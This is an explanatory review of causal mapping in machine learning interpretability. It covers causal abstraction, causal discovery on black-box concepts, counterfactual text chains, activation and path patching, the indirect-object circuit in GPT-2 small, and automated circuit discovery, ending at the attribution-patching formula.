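# Causal maps of machine learning models: how they explain outputs, what they cost and whether large models can be mapped

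## What a causal map of a model is

A causal map of a machine learning model is a diagram of variables and arrows that explains something the model does. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. Some maps take facts about the input as their variables, such as the income of a loan applicant, and others take internal parts of the model. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, ask whether an underlying concept of toxicity produced the refusal, or only the mention of a particular demographic group. Either account fits the one refusal, but they predict different behaviour on the next request, and the purpose of a causal map is to settle which is true. (Evaluators of social programmes use "causal mapping" for something else: in the diagrams that Powell, Copestake and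 Remnant (2023), in *Causal mapping for evaluators*, describe, an arrow records that somebody believes one thing influences another.)

### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. It consists of layers of units, and each unit turns the numbers it receives into a new number or list of numbers, called its activation. The calculation depends on stored weights, which set how strongly and in which direction one unit affects another, and biases, which shift the threshold at which a unit becomes active. A training procedure, not a developer, sets these numbers, adjusting them example by example to reduce the network's errors. For a language model, the examples are pieces of text, and the task is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model produces each new token by running the calculation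 once from input to output, which is called a forward pass.

The standard design for large language models is the transformer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain it by following a single token. The model first converts the token into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token regardless of the words around it. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice: once from a set of attention heads and once from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The running total is the token's residual stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the step in one line:

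h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the token's residual stream after layer l, a(l) is what the attention heads add and f(l) is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the scores into probabilities and samples the next token from the likely ones.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head assigns a weight to each earlier token, mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The stream for "bank" can therefore come to represent a riverbank when "water", "mud" and "fish" appear nearby. The MLP works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes on a signal only if the sum exceeds a threshold.

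*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since every head and every MLP adds to it. The stream does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. According to the same paper, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, and the stream in a large model can be tens of thousands of numbers wide. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

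### Causes, mechanisms and interventions

The notion of cause behind these maps owes most to the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Roughly, one thing causes another if manipulating the first in the right way would change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Its reading is correlated with storms, but moving the dial by hand doesn't bring a storm, because air pressure causes both. The manipulation also has to be surgical, meaning that any change in the effect must come through the supposed cause. Giving patients a drug, for example, can speed their recovery through a placebo effect even if the drug itself does nothing.

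The same idea supplies a standard for explanation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that explaining an outcome means identifying what made a difference to it, which lets us answer questions about what would have happened had things been different.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a set of mechanisms, one per variable. A mechanism is a function that returns its variable's value given the values of the others. An arrow runs from A to B if, for at least one setting of the remaining variables, changing only A changes the output of B's mechanism. A hard intervention on B replaces B's mechanism with a constant. B then no longer depends on any other variable, and the variables that depend on B are computed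 using the constant.

A simple example has three whole-number variables: X ranges from 0 to 5, Z from 0 to 10 and Y from 0 to 15. X's mechanism sets X to 3, Z's sets Z to 2X, and Y's sets Y to X + Z. Running the model gives Z = 6 and Y = 9. A second model is identical except that Y's mechanism sets Y to 3X.

| Intervention | X | Z | Y, if Y = X + Z | Y, if Y = 3X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
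| Set X to 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Set Z to 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Set X to 4 and Z to 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Set Y to 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who could only choose X and watch Z and Y could not tell these models apart, since X + 2X and 3X are the same number. In both models, Z and Y rise and fall together. Setting Z to 0 lowers Y by 6 in the first model and leaves it unchanged in the second, so only the first has an arrow from Z to Y. Mueller and colleagues call this drop the indirect effect, which is the output with Z at its natural value minus the output with Z at the value the experimenter chose. The fourth row shows Woodward's test for a direct cause, which changes X while holding everything but Y fixed. Y goes up in both models, so both have an arrow straight from X to Y. In the last row, X and Z do not change because arrows run one way.

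### Why an exact map can explain nothing

A neural network is already a causal model in this sense, since its units are the variables and its weights and biases determine the mechanisms. Mueller and colleagues treat the computation graph, the complete record of which operation feeds which, as the full causal graph from input to output. Anyone who has the weights can overwrite a single activation and let the computation continue. Geiger and colleagues point out that nobody can measure or manipulate the weather, a brain or an economy this precisely.

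So the exact map exists before any research begins, but it doesn't help explain the model's behavior. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that a complete mathematical description of a language model as one giant function would be useless for explaining what the network does in a particular context. Part of the problem is size. A model with 96 layers and a residual stream 10,000 numbers wide would have about 3.8 million MLP neurons, each with a new activation for every token of the text. But a smaller graph would not be much better if its variables still meant nothing to the reader. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the situation to being able to record and alter the neurons of a living brain without limit. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have held that even then, most of the work of explaining thought would remain. Researchers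 actually have this kind of access to artificial networks.

By the standard of difference-making, the exact map contains too much. Suppose a rock breaks a window. A physicist could list an enormous number of influences on the event, most of which affect only how the glass shatters, not whether it does. On the philosopher Michael Strevens's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out, an explanation of why the window broke leaves out those influences and keeps the rest. Carl Craver, another philosopher of science, holds that an explanation which omits relevant detail is only a sketch of a mechanism, while others reply that omitting such detail can improve an explanation. Even Craver's view gives little support for offering the weights as an explanation, because he demands only *relevant* detail, and most of the full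 graph is irrelevant to any one question about the model's behaviour.

A useful map therefore has to merge many small variables into a few meaningful ones and still be true. Geiger, Harding and Icard work through an example small enough to check by hand, a network with thirteen variables: four inputs, two rows of four hidden neurons, and an output. In the first hidden row, one neuron computes the first input minus the second, and another computes the second minus the first, with negative results set to zero. These two neurons are equal exactly when the first two inputs match. The other two neurons do the same for the third and fourth inputs.

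The whole network reduces to a small model with seven variables, made up of four inputs, two intermediate variables and an output. One intermediate variable records whether the first pair of inputs match, the other records whether the second pair match, and the output shows whether those two answers agree. Nothing in the small model corresponds to the network's second hidden row. The small model also predicts the effects of interventions on the network. With the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differ and the second pair match, so the network's answer is "disagree". Setting the first two hidden neurons to zero, the values they have when their inputs match, switches the answer to "agree". The small model gives the same answer when its first intermediate variable is set to "match".

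Some mergers would not work. For example, a group made of the first and third hidden neurons would contain half of each comparison and could not determine the result of either. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories, which are readable accounts that have nothing to do with a model's inner workings. Causal abstraction is their formal test of whether a merger accurately represents the model.

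### Correlations, scores and the model's own account

People often mistake other things for a causal map, most commonly a correlation between an activation and some property of the text. Researchers find these correlations with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with it. In the second of the two three-variable models above, a probe on Z would predict Y perfectly.

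An input-importance score estimates how much each part of the input, such as each word, influenced the output. Unlike a causal map, it leaves out the steps between input and output, even when the score is accurate.

The explanation a language model gives for its answer can also differ from the causal map. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When asked how, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers' map of the calculation instead shows two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. An importance score would not have exposed the discrepancy, because both numbers in the question matter in either method.

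Researchers tested the map by intervening on the model, which gives the map support that the model's reply lacks. The same "6 plus 9" component is active when the model completes the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the right answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced that component with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. To explain why the model's reply doesn't match the map, they propose that the model learned to describe addition from the explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition by a separate process. This seems a reasonable guess, and it suggests that a model's fluent account of carrying the 1 is weak evidence that it does so.

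### One answer or a general behaviour

Like the addition map, the next example explains a single output. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin". When they suppressed the model's internal representation of Texas and activated that of California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence about how the model answered this one question, but it does not establish that the model finds every capital this way. Even here, a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside the two-step path.

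The definition of an arrow explains part of the gap. An arrow needs only one setting at which it makes a difference, and an MLP neuron below its threshold passes nothing on, so a connection that matters in general may be idle on a given prompt. A map of a general behaviour has to cover a population of prompts, and it usually holds at some rate instead of always. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, picks the right name to complete a sentence that mentions two people. They took the outputs of a set of attention heads from one prompt and inserted them into the run on another, a technique called activation patching. The set counted as carrying the answer if the model then preferred the first prompt's name in more than a chosen share of 2,048 prompt pairs, such as 90%. The smallest set that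 passes may grow as the required share rises, so the user of such a map needs to know both that share and the prompts.

### Drawn from outside or from inside

A map drawn from outside the model includes only features of the input and the output. The experimenter changes the input and observes how the output changes. Such a map can be true without showing how the model works, just as a drug trial can establish that a drug brings about recovery without showing how, and for many decisions that is enough. A map drawn from inside also includes the steps between input and output.

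Evidence from inputs and outputs alone cannot always reveal those steps. He and colleagues built two small networks, one whose units feed back into each other and one in which the signal passes straight down a chain. Both have exactly the same relation between input and output at the delay at which they respond, so setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish them, no matter how many trials are run. Recording one interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials. Ordinary training also produces such differences. He and colleagues compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. One of the resulting models carried the answer to a task in a single attention head and another needed five, with similar accuracies of 99% and 97%.

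## Mapping a model from outside, through its inputs

Companies that sell access to a model usually let customers send inputs and read outputs, but don't share the weights. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser point out in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) that independent auditors often face the same restriction, because the model is its owner's intellectual property. Auditors can still draw a causal map if the map's variables are facts about the input.

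Single pixels or words make poor variables. Changing one background pixel in a photograph of a bird doesn't change the label, but photographing the bird against another background might. Maps drawn from outside the model therefore use concepts that a person understands and could change, such as fluid around the lung in an X-ray or the tone of a review.

### Postcode, income and a loan decision

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two postcodes, Northside and Southside. In Northside 800 applicants earn more than £40,000, and in Southside 300 do. One model approves everyone who earns more than £40,000 and ignores the postcode. Another approves everyone in Northside and ignores income.

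| Comparison | Income-only model | Postcode-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in Northside and in Southside | 80% and 30% | 100% and 0% |
| Approval rate of higher and of lower earners | 100% and 0% | 73% and 22% |
| Decisions that flip when only the postcode on the form changes | 0% | 100% |
| Decisions that flip when only the income on the form crosses £40,000 | 100% | 0% |

Someone who compared approval rates would wrongly conclude that postcode and income both matter to both models. Editing one box on the form and resubmitting it gives the right answer. Comparing applicants with equal incomes would also show that the income-only model doesn't use postcode, but only if the analyst suspects that income matters and has it on record. According to *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models* (Gao and Zhao, 2025), most existing tools for explaining models measure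 associations, so they can lead to the same mistake as comparing approval rates.

Editing the form does not show what would happen if an applicant moved house. Suppose that living in Northside gives people access to better-paid jobs, so that if everyone in Southside moved there, 40% of them would earn more than £40,000 instead of 30%. Under the income-only model, the move would raise their approval rate by ten points, even though the model ignores postcodes. The other 40 points of the gap between the postcodes would come from factors, such as family wealth, that affect both where people live and what they earn. A regulator can edit the form to find out whether the model uses the postcode, but also needs to know how postcodes affect incomes to find out whether the model puts people at a disadvantage because of where they live.

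Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, show the total and direct dependence of a black box's predictions on an input in one chart. The user supplies a causal model of the inputs, and the method adds the black box's prediction to it as another variable. For each person in a dataset, the method sets the chosen input to a series of values, uses the causal model to work out how the other inputs would respond, and runs the black box on the results. The average prediction at each value gives the total dependence. Holding the other inputs at their recorded values instead gives the direct dependence.

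The two can point in opposite directions. In their main example, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S. Without random noise, F = 2P³ and S = F − P². If P rises from 1 to 1.5 and funding follows, S rises from 1 to 4.5. If funding stays at 2, S falls from 1 to −0.25. Loftus and colleagues then trained a random forest, a common type of prediction model, on data from these equations. When funding stayed fixed, its predictions rose with parental income although true salaries fell, so an accurate map of the forest would be wrong about salaries.

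*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) also separates a model's prediction from the attribute it predicts. Pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray and the shadows cause the model's output, but the shadows do not cause pneumonia. The framework connects a causal model of the concepts to a mapping that turns concepts into pixels, which are then fed to the black box. It scores a concept by its probability of sufficiency, which is the chance, among cases where the concept is absent and the output is negative, that switching the concept on would make the output positive. In the loan example, moving to Northside would win approval for 10 of every 70 refused Southside applicants, or about 14%, assuming the move doesn't push anyone's income below the threshold.

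### Learning a map without editing anything

Both of these methods start from an existing causal model, whereas Sani and colleagues try to learn the map from data. They need a set of images, a list of concepts recorded for each image, and the model's prediction for each. An algorithm called Fast Causal Inference (FCI) starts by linking every pair of variables. It then removes the link between any two that are statistically independent, either outright or among cases with the same values of some other variables. The pattern of removals determines where arrowheads can go. The researchers supply one fact themselves, that the prediction cannot cause anything in the image.

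| Link between a concept and the prediction | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Concept → prediction | The concept is a cause of the prediction |
| Concept ↔ prediction | The concept is not a cause, and something unmeasured affects both |
| Concept ○→ prediction | The concept is a cause, or something unmeasured affects both, or both are true |
| No link | The two are independent once some set of measured variables is held fixed |

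A simulated test shows how observation alone can rule out a cause. The researchers generated pictures containing mixtures of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. They built a classifier whose output depended only on the two kinds of bar, and it labelled 77.89% of 20,000 images correctly. Then they left horizontal bars off the list of concepts, to imitate an analyst who had overlooked them. Triangles correlated with the output, because horizontal bars made triangles more common. FCI joined triangles to the output with a two-headed arrow, which correctly ruled them out as a cause and indicated that the list was missing something. It also correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause.

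Circles made this inference possible. In these pictures a circle makes a triangle more likely, so if triangles changed the output, circles would correlate with the output too, but they don't. The output cannot cause triangles either, so only a hidden common cause can explain why triangles and the output are correlated. The argument assumes that no two effects cancel exactly, and it works only where the data contain a variable like the circles.

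The other two experiments used real images. Sani and colleagues first trained a neural network to sort 3,538 bird photographs into nine groups, with 86.57% accuracy on test images. They condensed 312 annotated attributes into 26 concepts and ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were identified most often as causes or possible causes of the network's output. The second experiment used 240 chest X-rays, half of them from pneumonia patients, and a network that detected pneumonia with 74.55% accuracy on 55 test images. Over 100 resampled versions, three of seven findings were consistently identified as candidate causes. These were atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), infiltration (abnormal material in the lung tissue) and effusion (fluid around the lung). Masses and nodules did not appear to affect the output.

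These maps distinguish concepts that occupy the same place in an image. The researchers also applied LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools that score parts of an input by importance. Both highlighted large areas of bird or lung, so a user could not tell whether the wing's shape or its pattern affected the model's output.

The evidence that the real maps are correct is weak, though. Sani and colleagues find the X-ray result reassuring because doctors associate the three findings with pneumonia, but the network might have relied on something else. The comparison images came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so nearly every finding in the data should belong to a pneumonia case, which makes it hard to separate one finding's effect from another's. The bird map may also depend on the threshold for declaring two variables dependent. In a 2023 version of the paper, Sani and colleagues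 used a much stricter threshold, 0.00001 instead of 0.05, and listed size, eye colour and bill shape as the most stable causes, although its discussion still named the wings. In *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis* (2023), Robeer, Bex and colleagues criticise the method for never checking its graph against the model's behaviour, and propose such checks in their extension of the method to text.

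### Chains of edited texts

An analyst can ask a language model for new inputs. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses such inputs to map how a model classifies text. In the paper's toy example, the model reads a short description, such as "Today I ate a bright orange, mushy papaya," and decides whether the papaya is tasty.

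The model first classifies every text, and its answers replace the dataset's labels because the map has to explain the model's classifications, not whether the fruit is actually tasty. The model then reads small batches of labelled texts and proposes concepts that separate the classes, in this case softness and colour. For each text, it records which classes each concept supports. For example, being mushy supports "not tasty" and being bright orange supports "tasty". The procedure drops concepts that are usually absent or that usually support every class equally, and keeps at most five of the rest.

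Real texts cover only some combinations of concepts, so the procedure generates more texts. For each concept in turn, it picks a class at random. The model then rewrites the text so that the concept supports that class or, if the concept already supports it, removes that support. In this example, "mushy" becomes "firm". The model annotates the new text, and the procedure accepts it only if the chosen concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed. After a failure, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. Each accepted text is the starting point for the next edit, forming what the researchers call a chain. Each chain runs through all the concepts 11 times.

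Finally, the discovery algorithm σ-CG draws the graph from the annotations and predictions for all the accepted texts. Unlike FCI's usual graphs, its graphs may contain loops. The edits fill gaps in the data, and σ-CG then infers the arrows from patterns of independence, as FCI does, rather than by comparing the prediction before and after each edit.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied this to Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-OSS-20b. None of these language models was among the strongest available when the paper appeared. The tasks were to diagnose migraine, sinusitis or influenza from 1,448 synthetic patient descriptions, to judge 2,096 film reviews as positive or negative, and to choose the better of two replies to questions from Reddit. They drew a separate graph for each Reddit question, since what makes travel advice good may have little to do with what makes programming advice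 good.

Nobody knows the true graph for these models, so the researchers tested whether a variable's direct causes in their graph predict it better than other sets of concepts do. The direct causes predicted better than the average alternative in all 18 comparisons, and by 2 to 8 percentage points for the models' final answers. For example, the direct causes predicted Gemini's diagnoses correctly 67% of the time, compared with 61% for the average alternative and 33% for guessing.

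This is modest support for the graphs, because the test measures prediction rather than the effect of an intervention, and strong correlates would also pass it. The researchers had thousands of edited texts and could have checked whether editing a supposed cause changes the diagnosis more often than editing another concept, but they do not report such a test. They did check stability and found that, as the chains grew, the graphs for Gemini and Qwen stopped changing, while a few arrows in the gpt-OSS graphs continued to shift.

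On the medical task, all three models proposed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, which match variables the dataset's creators used to generate the descriptions. On film reviews, the lists differed. Gemini's included sincerity and focus, and gpt-OSS's included recommendation and tone. The graphs differed between models even where the concepts were similar. The researchers conclude that the models reason differently. They may be right, but each model also wrote and annotated its own texts, so some of the difference could come from the procedure.

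### Missing concepts and imperfect edits

The map can include only concepts that are on the list. The concepts for the birds came from human annotators, and those for the X-rays came from radiologists' reports. Sani and colleagues looked for a way to extract concepts automatically but found none that suited the task. Text is easier, and Robeer and colleagues computed features of Reddit comments such as their length and whether they contained male words. Letting the model propose the concepts saves labour, but Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues ran that step only once, and a different grouping of the texts might have produced a different list. Their graphs also require that the text affect the prediction only through listed concepts. Yet when they swapped the order of the two Reddit replies, the model's choice changed in more than 30% of cases. Order clearly affects the output, and it would be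 easy to miss when listing qualities such as clarity and practicality. To account for it, they presented every pair in both orders.

Missing concepts also distort the scores of those that remain. Sani and colleagues give an example using Shapley values, which score each feature by averaging what it adds to a prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added. Their model's output is aZ₁Z₃ + bZ₁ + cZ₂, and the analyst has no record of Z₃. When Z₁ is at its average value, a causal version of the Shapley method gives Z₁ a score of zero. With Z₃ included, the score is −a/2 times the covariance of Z₁ and Z₃, which need not be zero. Bjøru and colleagues assume that their concepts have no hidden common causes. FCI doesn't need that assumption, but it may mark every concept as only a possible cause.

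Controlled edits avoid this problem. The prediction is a fixed function of the input, so hidden factors can affect the output only through the input. An analyst who changes only one thing in the input can therefore attribute any change in the output to that edit. Sani and colleagues describe a case from 2020 in which Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When someone crudely lightened the hand's colour, the label changed to "monocular". This is more direct evidence than a graph learned from observations, though crude recolouring may also change contrast and edges.

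Edits to text are harder to limit to the intended change. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues illustrate an edit that reduces sensitivity to light by changing a headache that "gets worse in the light" to one that the patient has had "since this morning". The new sentence also says when the headache began, which could affect a diagnosis. Their acceptance rule would not detect this unless onset were on the list, and it allows one or two unintended changes anyway. The same model writes the edit and judges whether it worked, so a blind spot could affect both.

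Sampling is a further complication because a language model can then give different answers to the same prompt. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2026) therefore considers both what a model would have answered to a different prompt and what it might have answered. An auditor can repeat each query and compare how often each answer appears, or turn sampling off, as Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues did for classification.

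The number of queries varies widely between methods. FCI needs one prediction per image, so the X-ray map required 240 predictions, plus the annotations. A causal dependence plot with 1,000 people and 50 values of the chosen input requires 50,000, which a small model can handle easily. In the chain method, 11 rounds with five concepts give up to 55 new texts for each original. If every rewriting and every annotation is a separate call, that takes 110 calls when each first attempt succeeds and 660 when every edit needs all its retries. A thousand originals would therefore take between 110,000 and 660,000 calls, not counting the model's own classifications of the new texts.

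When different internal steps would give the same answers, as in the addition example, more queries would not show which steps a model takes. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues draw arrows between concepts and describe the result as a graph of the model's inference. But the concept values come from separate calls in which the model annotates a text, and nothing in the method shows that the model computes those values when it makes a diagnosis. An arrow from fever to fatigue might reflect a step in the diagnosis, or only a pattern in how the model writes and labels descriptions of patients. Telling these apart requires access to the model's activations.

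## Finding causes inside a model by changing its parts

The most direct way to test whether a unit inside a model affects the output is to overwrite the unit's activation and check whether the output changes. In language models, researchers usually do this with activation patching, which replaces the activation with the same unit's value from a run of the model on a different prompt.

### Swapping one activation between two prompts

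Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an example from grammar. "The manager" should continue with "is", and "The managers" with "are". To find out whether a certain attention head carries the subject's number, the experimenter takes four steps:

1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the head's activation.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record an output measure, such as the score for "is" minus the score for "are".
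3. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite the head's activation with the saved one and let everything after it recompute.
4. Subtract the measure in step 2 from the measure in step 3.

Researchers call the model's raw scores for possible next tokens logits, so the measure here is a logit difference. If it falls from 3 to 1, the head's effect is −2. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of a unit n as

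I(n) = L(M(x_clean | do(n ← n(x_noise)))) − L(M(x_clean))

Here M is the model, L is the output measure, x_clean is the prompt under study, x_noise is the other prompt, and "do" marks an intervention. This is the indirect effect as Mueller and colleagues define it, with the sign reversed. Researchers usually average it over many pairs of prompts.

The choice of prompt pair determines what the experiment can detect. A head that only registers that the subject is a noun would have nearly the same activation on both prompts, so swapping that activation would change almost nothing, even if the model could not produce a verb without that information.

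The swap can also go from the working prompt into the other one. Kramár and colleagues call this denoising, and they call the version above noising. Noising tests whether the behaviour depends on the unit's information, while denoising tests whether that information is enough to restore the behaviour.

### Isolating one connection

Activation patching measures a unit's total effect, through every path. To draw an arrow showing that one unit directly affects another, the experimenter has to block the other paths between them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to do this.

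Path patching tests whether one attention head, the sender, affects a model's output through a particular receiver, which can be another head or the final output itself. The experimenter first runs the original prompt and a second prompt, saving all the activations. In a third run, on the original prompt, the sender takes its value from the second prompt while every other head stays frozen at its original value. The change can then reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs, and the experimenter records the receiver's new input. A last run on the original prompt gives the receiver that input and recomputes everything after it. If the output changes, the sender affects it through that receiver. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later extended the technique to any number of paths.

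Two arrows in a row do not guarantee that the first unit affects the third. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life. But the boulder does not save the hiker, who would also have lived if it had not rolled. In a network, one unit may activate a second and also trigger something that cancels the second unit's effect. Mueller therefore advises reading each arrow as a claim about only the two units it connects.

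### What to put in place of a removed part

An ablation removes a unit's contribution, but the network still needs some number in its place.

| Replacement value | What it removes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The unit's whole contribution | Later units may rely on its usual value |
| Average over a set of prompts | Whatever varies across those prompts | The unit may never take that value in normal use |
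| Value from another prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | The result depends on which prompt the experimenter picks |

Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages instead. But an average can be just as unnatural. If the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is the centre, which they never reach. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer activations from another prompt because the model does produce those values.

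No single choice of replacement activations is best in every case. Conmy and colleagues also tested their search on two tiny transformers whose weights implement a known algorithm. The search recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from other inputs.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The study by Wang and colleagues became the standard example of this kind of work. They asked how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. A simple rule would solve the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs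 twice, and output the other.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They path-patched every head's direct route to the output, using replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching any of three late heads greatly reduced the logit difference. At the final word, "to", these heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name movers. Two other heads lowered the score of the names they attended to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads protect the model from confident mistakes.

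The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to Mary instead of John. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with a key from each earlier token. The information it copies from a token is called that token's value. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads, and patching all four made the name movers attend more to John. The researchers called them S-inhibition heads because they turn the name movers' attention away from the subject of the sentence.

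These four heads could be passing on John's name or John's position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which one signal or both were reversed or, for the name, random. The results fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and a random name counts as 0. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Position matters more than twice as much as the name, a difference that can't be inferred from the rule above.

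Path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads identified two groups of heads that supply the position signal. One group attends from the second "John" to the first. The other attends from the second "John" to the word after the first, using information from earlier heads that record which word came before. Altering the position signal in the outputs of both groups caused at least 88% of the drop seen when patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position caused less than 8%.

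| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Link the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
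| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

With all other heads set to their averages, these 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. The map also predicted that if the model works by detecting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John. This is good evidence for the map, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without it.

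The map left much unexplained. The researchers left the MLPs intact while studying the attention heads. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later MLPs destroyed the behaviour. The researchers also did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how the induction heads produce a position signal. Finally, they searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently. They found no large gap with random sets or whole groups, but a targeted search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost the size of the behaviour, so the model must have ways of finding the name that the map leaves out.

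The map may not cover other kinds of sentences either. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the same task, for example by adding a third person or changing the syntax. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both circuits worked on each other's sentences in only 3 of 21 pairs of variants. Only one of the two did in 14 pairs, and neither did in 4.

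### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues noticed that researchers who found circuits by hand had followed much the same routine. They chose a behaviour, a set of prompts, an output measure and a type of unit, and then ran patching experiments until only the important connections remained. The algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the patching. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, testing each unit's incoming connections one at a time. To test a connection, it replaces the activation passing through it with the one from a corrupted prompt. If this increases the distance between the model's output probabilities and the original ones by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the connection permanently. Otherwise it restores the connection.

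The first test was on how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these included all five types of component in the hand-made circuit. ACDC was less reliable in other tests. Its results depended heavily on the threshold, the output measure and the corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which it tried the connections.

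A search that judges every connection by one output measure can also miss parts of the mechanism. When ACDC used the logit difference on the names task, it missed the negative name movers, which lower that measure. Such a search can also miss units that shape an intermediate step but barely affect the output. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. An earlier map of how the model continues numbered lists included a component for "next item in a sequence", with no arrows leading into it. Mueller repeated the search with that component's activation as the target and found a chain from units for single numbers, to units for lists of numbers, to units for rising sequences.

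### Estimating the effect from a gradient

ACDC needs a new run of the model for every connection it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effects of all units at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes as each activation changes. Multiplying this by the difference between the unit's two activations gives the estimate:

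Î(n) = (n(x_noise) − n(x_clean)) · ∂L/∂n

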